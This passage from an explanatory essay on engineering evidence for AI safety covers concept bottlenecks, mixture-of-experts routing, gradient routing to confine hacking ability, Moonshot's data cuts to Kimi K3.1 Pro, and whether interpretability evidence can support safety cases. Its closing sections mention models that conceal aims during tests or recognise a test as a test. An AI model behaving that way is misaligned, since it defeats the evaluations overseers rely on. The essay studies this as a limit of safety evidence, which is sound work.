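where α sets how much the concepts matter. Engineers could then write rules in terms of the concepts, such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian", and check them with formal verification tools. They could also cut the network at these signals and assess the smaller pieces separately.

Their experiment covered only the search for concepts. They took a small network that recognised 15 kinds of traffic sign with 98.2% accuracy and tried to locate the digits on speed limit signs from its internal activity. For the digit 3, they compared the predicted area with the true one, on a scale where a perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores nearly 0. Their best training method scored 0.473, and several scored below 0.1. The scores don't show that the network ignored the digit, since the detector might have been poor at finding it. They did not enforce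 a concept, split the network or verify a rule, and they left pedestrian detection for future work.

Even a well-enforced "pedestrian" signal might not control the output if the later layers base the brake command partly on zebra crossings. Developers can prevent this by passing only the concept signals to the later layers, but the network would then lose any information that the listed concepts don't capture.

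### Why an "expert" has no assigned function

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many blocks of weights called experts, and only a few of them process each token. A small trained component called a router gives every expert a score for the token and selects the highest. If g is the weight that the router gives to each selected expert, the layer's output is

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …

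where x is the layer's input and E₁(x), E₂(x) and so on are the outputs of the selected experts. This saves computation, because most experts are idle at any moment.

Developers of a mixture-of-experts model usually choose only the number and size of the experts, not a specialty for each. They train the router and the experts together to predict text, and that objective doesn't assign chemistry to one expert and law to another. The router also chooses experts separately for each token at each mixture-of-experts layer, so a single sentence about medicine can pass through many experts.

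Developers often add a penalty that spreads tokens evenly, so that no expert is overloaded. The penalty works against a neat division of experts by subject. If program code made up 30% of the tokens and a layer had 64 equally loaded experts, code would have to occupy the equivalent of about 19 of them.

Experts may still specialise during training, but researchers would have to show this with the same tests they would use on any other group of neurons. Removing an expert is a poor test of its function, because the router can send its tokens to the next-best expert. The experts all add their results to a shared stream of activity that later layers read, rather than interacting only through narrow interfaces, so an error by one can affect every later layer.

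### Confining a capability to chosen weights

A more direct approach, called gradient routing, controls which weights learn from which examples. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Here, developers multiply each change by a number m, which is 1 for weights that the example may change and 0 for the others:

new weight = old weight − (step size) × m × (slope of the loss)

Developers could let texts about cyberattacks change only one block of weights, then delete that block before release. Unlike an expert in a mixture-of-experts model, the block would have an assigned purpose from the start.

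The assignment depends on accurate labels. If a filter recognises 95% of 100,000 texts about cyberattacks, the other 5,000 still train the ordinary weights. Those weights may also learn much of the ability from harmless material, because understanding how programs work is much of what it takes to understand how they break. Deletion could also remove useful abilities. When Armstrong and colleagues silenced neurons that were selective for code, the models became much worse at mathematics.

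To support a safety claim, developers would need to delete the block, test for the dangerous ability, and then measure how much further training restores that ability. The natural comparison is with a model that never saw the restricted texts, since confinement is unlikely to work better than leaving them out of training.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot provided a partial example of that comparison in October 2026. It planned to publish the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. As Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company also trained a version with that material included and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

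| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Training both versions was good practice because it showed the effect of the cuts, which lowered the score by 9.5 points. The uncut version had gained 57.2 points over K3, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. The remaining improvement presumably came from general training in programming, planning and using tools. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the new model received much more reinforcement learning than K3, across hundreds of kinds of task.

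K3.1 Pro isn't a clean test of removing a capability. Maier explains that it is built on the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. K3 could already solve a third of the tasks, and cutting material from the later training would not have erased what the base had learned. A model trained without such material from the start might score lower.

Still, an inability argument would not work for a model that solves 81% of the tasks. An attacker who fails against one target can try another, and anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further on the missing material. In a designed system, engineers can delete the module that performs a function and check that nothing else performs it. Moonshot could delete the texts that taught hacking most directly, but not the general skills that hacking requires. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so Moonshot could have removed the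 ability to hack if a single expert had contained it.

### How much weight this evidence can bear

Some researchers think that safety arguments must eventually rely partly on evidence from inside a network, because behavioural tests are not enough. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues this for claims that something is absent, such as a hidden aim. A model that conceals its aims during tests would pass any number of them. The paper also argues that narrow evidence about specific claims is already practical when a developer cooperates. Lee and colleagues include such evidence in their method for building safety cases, especially in arguments about why a system behaves as it does.

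Explanations might not need to be complete either. Engineers often rely on simplified models, such as a formula for stopping distance that treats tyre grip as constant. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* recommends looking for such "felicitous falsehoods" in a safety argument and assessing whether they are "true enough" for the decision. Some evidence also suggests that researchers could learn to read dependences from the weights. Ahmad and colleagues compared the core's outgoing weights with other components' incoming weights and found that how closely they matched predicted the strength of the coupling fairly well (rank correlation 0.73), but not whether a component would support or oppose the core.

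The opposing view is that, for now, this evidence can only supplement an argument that rests on something else. Barez and colleagues treat interpretability as one method among many and warn that a partial explanation can create false confidence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, similarly concludes from research on how models refuse harmful requests that findings about particular layers or directions can suggest useful tests but don't certify that a model is safe. Even *Position* describes extending assurance to internal evidence as a hypothesis to test, not a guarantee.

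The second view fits the current results better, at least for structure that researchers recover after training. The stopping-distance formula is "true enough" because engineers know when it fails, for example on ice, and can allow for that. Nobody yet knows when a graph of features fails. The evidence is also more useful for challenging a safety claim than for supporting one. Finding that a model represents a test as a test gives developers a good reason to distrust the test's result, but if researchers find no such representation, it may still exist in the part of the model that their tools don't explain.

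Imposed structure can already support a safety case where it creates real boundaries, as between separately trained modules, because engineers can specify and test what crosses them. For structure inside a network, predicting failures in advance would be convincing evidence. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how much an explanation improves people's predictions of a model's behaviour. A safety engineer would want this measured on rare, dangerous inputs that the researchers had not seen, and again after the next update.
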